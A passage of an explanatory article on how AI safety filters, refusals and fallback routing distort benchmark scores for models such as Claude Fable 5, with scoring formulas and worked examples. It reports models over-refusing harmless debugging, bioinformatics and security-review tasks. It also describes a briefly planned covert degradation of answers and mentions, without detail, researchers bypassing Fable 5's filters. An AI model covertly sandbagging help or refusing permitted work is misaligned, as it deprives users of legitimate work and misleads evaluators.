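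The API sends the model name when a streamed answer begins, so a script that saves it then will have the wrong name if Opus 4.8 takes over later. Searching for handover markers finds the first switch but misses the sticky requests that follow. Checking `usage.iterations` catches both the switch and the sticky requests.

### How Inspect handles refusals and fallbacks

Evaluators don't have to write all of these checks themselves. Inspect is the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, and *Fallbacks*, part of its documentation, explains how Inspect handles Claude's filters.

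Inspect records a refusal as `content_filter`. By default, Inspect still scores the task, typically as zero. UK AISI warns that this score is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The refusal is in the log, but a reader who sees only the final score won't know about it.

An evaluator can change this with the `fail_on_refusal` setting, which turns each refusal into an error that includes the refusal's category. On its own, the setting stops the entire evaluation at the first refusal, so the evaluator has to combine it with another option to record the affected tasks and continue.

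A different setting, `fallback_models`, turns on Anthropic's fallback. Inspect then records the names of the model requested and the model that answered, along with the number of requests that fell back. It adds up the fallbacks for each task and shows the total in the list of results. It also counts requests that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback model. Evaluators can therefore find every task on which Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests without searching the text for markers.

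The fallback setting works only through Anthropic's API. On Amazon Bedrock and other cloud platforms, or in batch mode, Inspect ignores the setting and gives a warning. If two evaluators run the same command but only one uses a supported route, that evaluator may get answers from Opus 4.8 where the other gets refusals. Anyone who overlooks the warning could mistake the difference for a change in the model.

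Evaluations may also differ in whether they retry refused requests. One of Inspect's built-in agents retries a refused request three times by default, while another doesn't retry. Anthropic says that resending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, so the effect may be small, but retries could still matter for requests near the filter's threshold.

Some benchmarks also use a model to grade the answers, and that model may have its own filters. A grader that receives a working exploit might refuse to grade it. Evaluators can configure Inspect's refusal settings separately for the grader and the model under test.

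UK AISI says in Inspect's documentation that the API doesn't report the category of a refusal when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's current documentation shows the category inside the handover marker. An evaluator who wants to report how many handovers were about biology and how many were about hacking should check that the saved responses include the category.

### Claude Code and other tools

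Claude Code needs no setup for fallback, at least when it connects directly to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, Claude Code switches models automatically and shows a notice in the main conversation. That notice may be enough for someone watching the screen, but an evaluator running hundreds of tasks relies on saved files. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that when outside evaluators tested Fable 5 in June, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, some switches happened mid-task, and the evaluators had to use the log events to separate Fable 5's work from Opus 4.8's.

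After a switch, a Claude Code session stays on the fallback model until someone changes it back. If a filter flags the third step of a 50-step task, Opus 4.8 may carry out the remaining 47, including steps that no filter would have stopped. The count of flagged requests would be one, which greatly understates how much of the task Opus 4.8 did.

In biology tasks, the first flagged request moves a Fable session to Opus 5, which has its own biology filters and no fallback model for that subject. If those filters flag a later request, the session gets a refusal. Someone who sees only the refusal might blame Fable 5, although the session had switched to Opus 5 several steps earlier.

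The fallback model may also run on settings other than its defaults. Claude Code carries over the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons. For example, Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort by default, so if a session falls back from it to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 also runs at medium, although its own default is high. Its answers may then be worse than they would be in a separate test.

Users can set Claude Code to ask them before it switches models. If nobody is there to answer, as may happen in an automated run, the flagged request ends in a refusal. A setting that an evaluator chose for everyday work could therefore change a benchmark result. The version of Claude Code also matters, because older versions sent every flagged Fable 5 request to the default Opus model, whatever its subject.

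Some tools built by other companies have given users less information. In a forum thread titled *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a Cursor user suspected that Opus was answering some requests. Cursor's team confirmed that the editor had no indicator and still showed these requests as Fable 5. The switch appeared only in the usage and billing breakdown. An evaluator testing Fable 5 through Cursor at that time would have had to check that breakdown to find out which model had answered.

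### Errors, delays and rerouting at OpenAI

OpenAI's API may respond to the exploit request with an error. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes extra safeguards for models that the company rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. These safeguards check for suspicious activity across an account's traffic. If the activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily suspend access to the model, and requests return an error with the code `cyber_policy`.

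OpenAI also checks individual requests from organizations whose data it has agreed not to keep. A single suspicious request can return the same error even if the account is below the threshold for suspension. In a streamed answer, the error may arrive after some of the text. So an evaluator who arranges zero retention to protect secret test questions may encounter blocks that another customer wouldn't.

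The difference between an error and a normal response can distort a comparison between companies. Many scripts retry after an error in case the network or server had a temporary problem. If the retries fail, a script may leave the task out of the results. The same script would treat Anthropic's refusal as a finished answer and mark it wrong. It could therefore count blocked tasks against Claude but drop them for OpenAI's model, without the evaluator deciding to treat the two differently.

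A request may also have to wait for an additional safety check, according to an OpenAI help page about GPT-5.6. The answer continues if it passes, and otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". The wait could count as a failure on a benchmark with a strict time limit, even if OpenAI eventually allows the answer.

While the check is running, Codex may offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. Codex switches only if the user accepts, and OpenAI promises not to switch models silently "through this control". That promise doesn't cover all rerouting. According to OpenAI's Daybreak troubleshooting guide, some products may show users a message that OpenAI sent their request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. Evaluators should save these messages along with the answers.

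OpenAI's account-level checks mean that one benchmark can affect the next. After many requests that look risky, the additional checks may apply to every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, so a history benchmark run the day after a hacking benchmark may be slower. A suspension can do more damage because it can last up to seven days and may cover the whole organization if the evaluator hasn't given each user a separate identifier. Running the hacking tasks last, or from a separate organization, would reduce the risk.

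Anthropic may also consider an account's history. Its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "a range of account trust signals" as part of the company's work to reduce false alarms, but doesn't list them. Two evaluators with the same access tier might therefore get different results from the same request without being able to see why.

### The limit that users could not see

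The original system card for Fable 5, published on June 9, 2026, described a different safeguard for requests about frontier AI development, such as designing the systems used to train large models. Fable 5 would answer these requests instead of refusing them or handing them to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic would make its help less effective without telling the user. Possible methods included changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activations, and adjusting the model with a small amount of extra training.

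Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models had become able to speed up their own development. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic argued that enforcing this through the safeguards would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the terms. In the revised system card, Anthropic added that it worried about speeding up other companies that might build equally risky systems without comparable protections, although it was uncertain how serious this risk was.

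In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected some of their responses in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work underhandedly. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who had previously helped lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared the limit would also affect people developing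 AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Some of these critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction itself. In his review, Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but called the hidden method a serious mistake.

Anthropic apologized but defended its original choice to hide the safeguard on practical grounds, in an explanation that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false alarms. The company now considered this "the wrong tradeoff".

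Anthropic reversed its decision in about a day. By June 10, it had told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11. The restriction remains as the `frontier_llm` category. This disappointed Willison, who wanted the company to drop it.

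A hidden limit is worse for measurement than a refusal because the evaluator can't count the affected tasks. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 tasks and a filter visibly blocks another 10. If the filter didn't affect the other tasks, the model would have solved between 70 and 80 without it. Now suppose the provider instead secretly weakens those 10 answers and they all fail. The evaluator sees 70 successes and 30 failures but can't tell which failures the limit caused, so can only place the unrestricted score between 70 and 100.

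Running the test again wouldn't correct the score. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of chance, but a filter that applies every time still lowers the average, so the evaluator would become more confident in a number that is too low.

The 0.03% estimate is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with training AI models, so an evaluator can't use it to work out how large the error would be. On a benchmark about building training systems, the limit might apply to most of the tasks. People use such benchmarks to judge how much AI could speed up AI research, so a hidden limit would make the model look less capable in the area that led Anthropic to restrict it.

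Anthropic's point about false alarms has some merit, because a narrow hidden limit might change fewer scores than a broad visible filter that blocks many harmless tasks. But only Anthropic would know how many scores the limit had changed. To find out, an outside evaluator would need access to the same weights with the limit turned off, which an ordinary account doesn't provide.

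## How the scoring of blocked tasks changes the result

Even with complete logs of which tasks a filter affected, an evaluator has to decide how to count them. Vals AI faced this choice in September 2026, when it tested Claude Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench, a benchmark named after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks.

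Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports an SRE Bench score of 22.90% with that help, and 10.69% if every assisted task counts as a failure. The same results give 41.8% on the tasks Fable 5.1 answered by itself. Someone could truthfully publish any of these numbers as the model's score.

### Calculating the three scores

The scores depend on three quantities:

- *b* is the share of tasks that a filter blocked, meaning that it stopped or redirected at least one request.
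- *p* is the pass rate on the tasks that the requested model answered throughout.
- *f* is the pass rate on the blocked tasks when a fallback model takes over.

Here b is the share of tasks that were blocked, p is the share of answered tasks that the requested model passed, and f is the share of blocked tasks that passed with the fallback model's help. The blocked-as-failure score is (1 − b)p, because blocked tasks count as zero. The blended score adds the blocked tasks that passed, so it is (1 − b)p + bf. The answered-only score is p, because it leaves blocked tasks out of both the passes and the total.

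Vals AI published enough data to calculate all three values. On 262 tasks, a score of 22.90% is 60 passes, and the 10.69% score, which counts only passes without assistance, is 28. Fable 5.1 answered 67 tasks alone and passed 28 of them, so p is 41.8%. The other 32 passes came from the 195 assisted tasks, so f is 16.4%.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, fallback models helped with only 23 of 267 tasks. (The benchmark has 89 tasks, so Vals AI seems to count three attempts at each.) Fable 5.1's score fell from 85.02% (227 passes) to 79.03% (211 passes) when the assisted attempts counted as failures.

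| | Formula | SRE Bench | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked share | b | 74.4% | 8.6% |
| Blocked-as-failure score | (1 − b)p | 10.7% | 79.0% |
| Blended score | (1 − b)p + bf | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Answered-only score | p | 41.8% | 86.5% |

The gap between the blended and blocked-as-failure scores is bf, the share of tasks the filter blocks multiplied by the fallback model's success rate on those tasks. On SRE Bench, the fallback models rarely succeeded, but they handled so many tasks that they more than doubled the score. On Terminal-Bench, they passed 16 of the 23 attempts they helped with, which added only 6 points.

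Vals AI publishes each score with a standard error, which measures how much the score might vary by chance. The standard error is 2.6 points for the blended SRE Bench score. Changing the scoring rule moves that score by 12.2 points, nearly five times as much.

The formulas also work for benchmarks that give partial credit, with average marks in place of pass rates. They don't work for ratings based on head-to-head comparisons, such as the Elo ratings that Artificial Analysis uses for office work.

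An evaluator can calculate all three scores from one run if fallback is on and the log identifies the assisted tasks, as UK AISI's Inspect log does. A run with fallback off gives no value for f, so the evaluator would have to rerun the blocked tasks to get a blended score.

A score recalculated by counting blocked tasks as failures may differ slightly from the score of a real run without fallback. Suppose Fable 5.1 has nearly finished a long task when a filter redirects one minor request to Opus 4.8. The recalculation counts the whole task as failed. Without fallback, the agent might have rephrased the request and carried on, or it might already have saved files good enough to pass.

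### What the scores imply about underlying capability

None of these scores directly measures what the model could do without the filter. That unfiltered score is (1 − b)p + bm, where m is the pass rate the requested model would have achieved on the blocked tasks. An evaluator with an ordinary account can't observe m. Each of the three scores equals the unfiltered score only under a particular assumption about it:

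- The blocked-as-failure score is right if the model would have failed every blocked task (m = 0).
- The blended score is right if the model would have done exactly as well as the fallback model (m = f).
- The answered-only score is right if the model would have done as well on the blocked tasks as on the others (m = p).

Without any such assumption, m could be anything from 0 to 1, so the unfiltered score lies between (1 − b)p and (1 − b)p + b. Statisticians use the same reasoning when some people don't answer a survey question.

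On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1's score without the filter could be anywhere from 10.7% (28 tasks passed), if it failed every blocked task, to 85.1% (223 tasks passed), if it passed them all. That range is so wide that readers can learn almost nothing from it about how good the model is at this work. On Terminal-Bench, the range is 79.0% to 87.6%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

The range is always b wide, so extra attempts don't narrow it if the filter keeps blocking the same share of tasks. The range is also reliable only if the filter didn't change any of the answers it let through, so a hidden limit like the one Anthropic briefly used on Fable 5 in June would make it unreliable.

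If the requested model is at least as good as its fallback on the blocked tasks, the blended score becomes the lower limit, and the range for SRE Bench narrows to between 22.9% and 85.1%. This assumption is reasonable, but it can fail because a newer or more expensive model isn't better at everything.

Anthropic's tests offer a rare check on these calculations because the company could run the same weights with and without the filters. Digital Applied (2026), citing the system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through.

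The 3.7-point gap between Fable 5's blended score and Mythos 5's score should equal b(m − f), apart from chance. Dividing the gap by b, which is 0.209, suggests that handing over to Opus 4.8 lowered the pass rate on the affected trials by about 18 points. The blended score therefore modestly underestimated underlying capability. Counting the blocked trials as failures would have underestimated it more and capped the score at 79.1%, since 20.9% of the trials were blocked.

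### Why blocked tasks aren't a random sample

Filters block tasks because of their content rather than at random, so the answered-only score may not be a fair estimate of how the model would do on the whole benchmark. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, the model fell back on 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam but on only 2% of Artificial Analysis's office-work tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw a refusal rate of nearly 100% on questions about biology and cybersecurity.

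A benchmark's subject doesn't reliably predict how much a filter will block. WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes a security test of 200 tasks that required the model to fix real vulnerabilities. Fable 5 attempted all of them without a safety refusal.

Selective blocking can make a model look better than an equally capable one when blocked tasks are left out of the score. Suppose two models each pass 90% of the 60 ordinary programming tasks in a benchmark and 40% of its 40 security tasks. Both score 70%. Now suppose one provider's filter blocks 30 of the security tasks. Its model answers the other 70 tasks and passes 58, so its answered-only score is 83%, 13 points higher than the other model's. The evaluator can remove this difference by scoring both models on the same 70 tasks, where each gets 83%.

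The bias can also go the other way. Anthropic's cautious June filters blocked some fairly easy security work. If a filter mostly removes tasks the model would have passed, the answered-only score is too low.

A comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 shows how a few refusals can affect a close result. In *Claude Fable 5 vs Opus 4.8*, Fortuin and Fernandez (2026) tested both models for the software company Tessl on everyday tasks for AI agents. They scored each task out of 100 for following instructions and reaching the goal, and left out the 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused. On the 917 tasks that both models completed, Fable 5 averaged 92.9 and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0 when the agents had written guidance. Fortuin and Fernandez considered this difference to be within the noise.

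This comparison is matched, since both averages cover the same 917 tasks. But Opus 4.8 completed the 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused. If those refusals count as zero, Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks falls to 90.3. Opus 4.8 would then lead unless it averaged less than about 32 on those 26 tasks, which seems unlikely given its average of 92 on the rest. With fallback on, Opus 4.8 would have answered the refused tasks for Fable 5, and Fable 5's lead would have stayed at about 0.9 points. The scoring rule can therefore change which model wins even when under 3% of tasks are blocked.

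Four of the refused tasks were defensive security reviews, including a request to check a web application for vulnerabilities before it went live. Five were routine bioinformatics tasks, such as checking the quality of genetic data, and one was a literature review on AI in drug discovery. A biology laboratory that relied on the 917-task comparison would miss several of the tasks most relevant to its work.

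Rescoring every model on the same tasks makes the comparison fair, but only for the kinds of task that remain. On SRE Bench, that would mean comparing models on 67 of 262 tasks. With so few tasks, Fable 5.1's score of 41.8% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The number of shared tasks also falls as more models are compared. If ten models each lost a random 5% of tasks, independently of one another, only about 60% of the benchmark (0.95^10) would be left for comparing all ten.

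Non-random blocking also makes the fallback pass rate hard to interpret. On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 passed 41.8% of the tasks it answered alone, while only 16.4% of the assisted tasks passed. The fallback models may be weaker, the blocked tasks may be harder, or the switch between models may have disrupted the work. Running a fallback model alone on all 262 tasks would help separate these explanations by showing whether the blocked tasks were harder for it.

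### The same choice in clinical trials

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients in a trial stop taking the drug. They can count every patient in their assigned group, whatever the patient later took (an intention-to-treat analysis), or count only the patients who followed the treatment plan (a per-protocol analysis).

An answered-only score, which leaves out blocked tasks, resembles a per-protocol analysis of a drug trial, which leaves out patients who didn't follow the assigned treatment. Patients who stop taking a drug may be sicker than the rest or may have had worse side effects, so leaving them out can make the drug look better than it is. An answered-only score can likewise make a model look better than it is if the filter blocks the harder tasks.

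A blended score resembles an intention-to-treat analysis in which some patients switch to a rescue medicine. The result describes what happens to everyone who starts on the drug, including those who switch. A doctor choosing what to prescribe may want that result, but it's a poor measure of the drug's own effect if many patients switch. Some trials count a patient who needs rescue medicine as a treatment failure, just as the blocked-as-failure rule counts a blocked task as a failure.

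Evaluators can give the same task to every model, so they can find the tasks that one model's filter blocked and remove them from the rival's score too. Medical researchers can't make the same correction when a trial gives each patient only one treatment, as is usual, because nobody knows which patients on the placebo would have stopped taking the drug if they had been given it.

The blended score isn't necessarily the right default for benchmarks, even though intention-to-treat analysis is often standard for a trial's main result. Trials usually measure what happens when doctors prescribe a drug, whereas an evaluator's readers may want to know what the model itself can do.

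### How evaluators scored Fable 5

#### Artificial Analysis: one blended score

Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5 a blended score of 64.9 on its Intelligence Index in June 2026. The model ranked first, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from another company. Fallback occurred in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions.

The announcement doesn't include a score that counts blocked tasks as failures. Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller than the share of tasks with fallback, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether it would have stayed ahead under that rule. Any estimate would be inexact because the index weights whole benchmarks, and some contain many more tasks than others.

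On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with Opus 4.8 answering the 9% of questions that were blocked. Opus 4.8 scored more than 7 points lower by itself. If it did about as well on the blocked questions as on the others, it contributed roughly 4 points to Fable 5's score. Counting blocked questions as failures would then give Fable 5 about 49%, still higher than Opus 4.8's own score. But if Opus 4.8 answered nearly all of the blocked questions correctly, Fable 5 would fall to about 44% and could lose first place.

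For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 66 and measured fallback differently, by output tokens, about 4% of which came from fallback models. This isn't the same as b, the share of blocked tasks. A blocked science question might need only a short answer, while an unblocked programming task can produce thousands of tokens, so the share of blocked tasks could be much larger than the share of fallback tokens. A reader therefore can't put the 4% into the formulas or compare it with June's 8%.

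#### Vals AI: two scores

Vals AI also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the blended scores and explains that the fallback mainly affected Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, and two other academic benchmarks. Vals AI also published scores that counted refusals as failures.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's overall index hardly changed when it received no credit for fallback, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

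The formulas show that the filter caused almost all of this drop. The two GPQA scores differ by 37.6 points, so the filter must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 passed 55.56% of the total without help. So Fable 5 must have passed at least 89% of the questions it answered itself. The 94th place on its own might make the model seem bad at science, but the second place includes Opus 4.8's answers to around two-fifths of the questions, which readers wouldn't know from the rank alone.

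In September, Vals AI gave both scores for several benchmarks when it announced Fable 5.1's results, along with the number of assisted tasks for two of them. The effect on the overall index was again small, a drop from 67.87% to 66.85%. The score on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark also fell, from 6.67% to 5.83%, a loss of an eighth of the model's passes, though a reader might not expect a filter for biology or hacking to affect legal tasks.

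#### Agents' Last Exam: separate results for diverted tasks

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone from those in which its safeguards diverted some of the work to Opus 4.8. The benchmark consists of long professional tasks, such as parsing financial filings or editing 3D models, and a program checks most of the results. An agent that refuses and leaves no output gets zero, but with Claude Code's automatic fallback, Opus 4.8 could continue where Fable 5 stopped.

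*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports these pass rates:

| Tasks | Fable 5 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 worked alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work | 17.6% | Not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

GPT-5.5's score changes slightly between the rows, which suggests that the evaluators rescored it on the tasks Fable 5 completed alone. For Opus 4.8, the article's comparison gives 15.8%, the same as its score on the whole benchmark in the paper, so the evaluators may not have rescored it.

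GPT-5.5 must have passed about 25% of the diverted tasks to bring its overall result up from 23.8% to 24.0%. So the tasks that triggered Fable 5's filters don't seem to have been unusually hard. The lower pass rate of 17.6% probably has more to do with Opus 4.8 or the handover than with the tasks.

The article reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but this doesn't fit the pass rates. An overall result of 22.0% requires that about 15% of the tasks were diverted, since 0.85 × 22.8 + 0.15 × 17.6 is approximately 22.0. With 35% diverted, the overall result would have been 21.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, and Sun and colleagues also give 22.0% in their main results. The 15% and 35% may come from different sets of runs, or the 35% may include flags that didn't lead to a diversion, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

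The discrepancy could change the order of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. If the safeguards diverted 15% of the tasks, Fable 5 would score about 19% with blocked tasks counted as failures, ahead of Opus 4.8's 15.8%. If they diverted 35%, Fable 5 would score about 15%, slightly behind. The higher share would also widen the range for Fable 5's unfiltered score from roughly 19–35% to 15–50%. The estimate for GPT-5.5 depends less on the share, at about 24% or 25% in either case.

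### The case for each rule

The best argument for a blended score is that it describes what users get when fallback is on, which is the default in Claude Code. A company that plans to use fallback should care whether its tasks get done, whichever model finishes them.

The blended score can give one model credit for another's work. On ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on every task, according to the chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. That makes b equal to 1, so the blended score is just f. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* lists scores of 79–88% for Opus 4.8 and 84–93% for Mythos 5 on this benchmark. A blended score for Fable 5 would therefore be a second measurement of Opus 4.8, and it could rise without any change to Fable 5 if Anthropic chose a better fallback model.

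Scoring blocked tasks as failures avoids this, and it suits developers who leave fallback off. It also raises a provider's score when its filter stops blocking harmless tasks that the model can do.

If blocked tasks count as failures, a zero can mean either that the model couldn't do the task or that the filter stopped it from trying. A government office assessing the risk of cyberattacks could mistake a low score for evidence that the model is harmless, even though the same weights might score very well without the filter. The rule also penalizes blocks that most people would want. If a task asks for working ransomware, a filter that stops the request is working as intended, and counting the block as a failure makes the more cautious provider look worse.

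Answered-only scoring comes closest to isolating the requested model's own work. It can help a researcher compare two models on the tasks that neither filter affected, but it may be far too optimistic for a customer. Fable 5 passed at least 89% of the GPQA questions it answered, but a chemist would also need to know that about two-fifths of the questions went to another model. ProgramBench has no answered-only score because Fable 5 completed no tasks by itself.

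*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* suggests publishing a "hit safeguard %" beside each result. This would help most beside a score that counts blocked tasks as failures, because readers could then calculate the answered-only score and the full range for the unfiltered one. With a blended score, they still wouldn't know how many of the passes came from the fallback model. For Humanity's Last Exam, for example, Artificial Analysis published the percentage and the blended score, but readers can only guess how much Opus 4.8 contributed.

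If an evaluator publishes the blocked-as-failure score, the blended score and b, readers can apply whichever scoring rule suits them. Vals AI published all three for SRE Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### How leaderboards label fallback

Artificial Analysis includes the fallback in the model's name. Its *Claude Fable 5* page uses the label "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)", where "Max" is the effort setting. For the newer version, it changed the label to "Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback)". Readers can still see that another model may have answered, but not which one. According to the September announcement, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If that routing changes, the same label will describe a different combination of models.

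Other leaderboards show less. One ranking on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, for reading professional charts, lists "Claude Fable 5.1 (Adaptive/Max)". The label gives the reasoning setting but not whether fallback was on. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has columns for effort and for the software that runs each agent, but none for fallback or refusals. That ranking includes no Fable model, although Fable 5.1 appears in several others on the same page.

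| Source | How it labels the model | What the label reveals about fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5 | "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)" | Fallback was on, and Opus 4.8 was the fallback model |
| Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.1 | "Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback)" | Fallback was on |
| Vals AI | "Claude Fable 5.1" | Nothing, but a note on the page gives both scores for several benchmarks |
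| Sun and colleagues | "Claude Code (Fable 5)" | Nothing |
| Surge AI | "Claude Fable 5.1 (Adaptive/Max)" | Nothing |
| Snorkel AI | "Fable 5.1" | Nothing |

Missing labels matter most where a filter could plausibly explain a low score. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on tasks from researchers' own work, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Fable 5.1 at 40.0%. Fable 5.1 may be worse at these tasks, but if many of them involved biology, refusals or handovers to an older model could account for part of the gap. Readers can't check this because the ranking doesn't report what share of tasks was blocked.

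A label can also describe the filters without mentioning fallback. LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* page records that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 4 Argon with "safety filters on". This rules out a special unfiltered version, but a reader would still need to know how many tasks the filters affected.

Evaluators do not yet label the newest models in a common way. The top entries on Snorkel AI's page include Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but not Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis announced that a model from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 release ranked second on its index, but the headline did not mention fallback. A fallback label might not be enough for an OpenAI model, because a blocked request may end in an error instead of a fallback. Readers would need to know how many tasks ended that way and how the evaluator counted them.

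## Why one model name can score differently later

A model label that is accurate when an evaluator publishes it can mislead readers a month later. Claude Fable 5 returned on July 1, 2026, after a suspension of almost three weeks, with the same name but a stricter cybersecurity filter. When several evaluators reran their benchmarks, one debugging score fell by 60 points, while a score for professional work hardly changed.

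### Fable 5 before and after its suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that barred foreign nationals from using them. It was reacting to the Amazon researchers' method of getting around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic warned that the classifier would also send more harmless requests to Opus 4.8 during routine coding and debugging.

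This gave evaluators a natural experiment, an event that changes one thing and leaves most others alone. Anthropic announced a new filter but no change to the model's weights, so any difference between benchmark scores from before and after should mainly reflect the filter.

Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, had results from both periods. Its APEX-SWE benchmark covers two kinds of software engineering. Integration tasks involve building and connecting systems, and Observability tasks involve finding faults from the logs and measurements that running software produces. Its APEX-Agents benchmark covers law, investment banking and consulting. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives these pass rates for single attempts:

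| Benchmark | June | July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE | 65.5% | 54.8% | −10.7 |
| APEX-SWE, Integration only | 61.33% | 59.33% | −2.0 |
| APEX-SWE, Observability only | 69.67% | 50.33% | −19.3 |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

The APEX-SWE score is the average of its two categories, so Observability accounts for 9.7 of the 10.7 points lost. Anthropic counts debugging and log analysis as harmless, so by its own standard most of the blocks that caused this drop were probably false alarms.

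Mercor didn't publish the number of Observability attempts that went to Opus 4.8, but its figures allow a rough estimate. *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) put Fable 5 ahead of Opus 4.8 by 26 points in this category in June. If handing an attempt to Opus 4.8 lowered the pass rate by 26 points on average, about three-quarters of attempts must have been handed over to produce the 19.3-point drop (19.3 ÷ 26). The share could be lower if the filter mostly affected tasks where Fable 5 had a bigger advantage, or if switching models disrupted work already under way. Chance aside, it can't be below 19%, because each handover can at most turn one pass into a failure.

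Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 10.7-point drop. Mercor gave its June APEX-SWE score a margin of 6.2 points either way. If the July score had a similar margin, the margin for the difference would be about 8.8 points, less than the drop. The 2-point change in Integration could easily be due to chance.

The June baseline has two weaknesses. First, Mercor ran its June tests before the public launch, so if its early access had lighter filters than ordinary accounts, the new classifier caused only part of the drop. Second, Mercor's APEX-Agents figures for the June model changed between the two posts, from 45.0% and an average of 924,000 tokens per run in June to 43.6% and 1.37 million tokens in July, without explanation. Mercor reports in both posts that the June model solved 246 of 480 tasks, so it may have kept the runs and changed how it calculated the averages. The July score is 1.7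 points below the original 45.0%, still well within the June margin of 4.1 points.

#### BridgeBench and Arena

On BridgeBench, a benchmark from the company BridgeMind AI, Fable 5's debugging score fell much further, from 86.2 in June to 25.9 in July. Only 3 of the 12 tasks reached Fable 5, and BridgeBench gave zero to those that fell back to Opus 4.8.

The July score of 25.9 doesn't quite fit this description. If all 12 tasks had equal weight, three answers and nine zeros would give at most 25. So either BridgeBench weights some tasks more than others, or the score includes something besides the task marks. For example, if Fable 5 did as well on the three tasks as it had on the whole set in June, they would need to carry about 30% of the weight. The discrepancy is too small to change the result, but it means readers can't convert the published score into a count of solved tasks.

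Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, recorded almost no change in its ratings of Fable 5.

These results are compatible because the tests measured different things. BridgeBench tested the subject that the new filter affected most and gave no credit for Opus 4.8's answers. Mercor tested the same subject, but Opus 4.8 could still earn points after a handover, so the Observability score fell by much less. APEX-Agents consists of legal and financial work, which a cybersecurity filter would seldom stop.

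Arena's voters choose their own prompts, and even on its coding board, having another model answer a few of them would have little effect on a rating. On June 11, *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) recorded Fable 5 at 1665 on that board, 98 points ahead of a version of Opus 4.7. If a model 98 points weaker had answered 5% of the coding prompts, Fable 5's rating would have fallen by only about 5 points. A rating that pools votes over time would fall even less at first, because the votes from June would still count.

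#### Whether the model got worse

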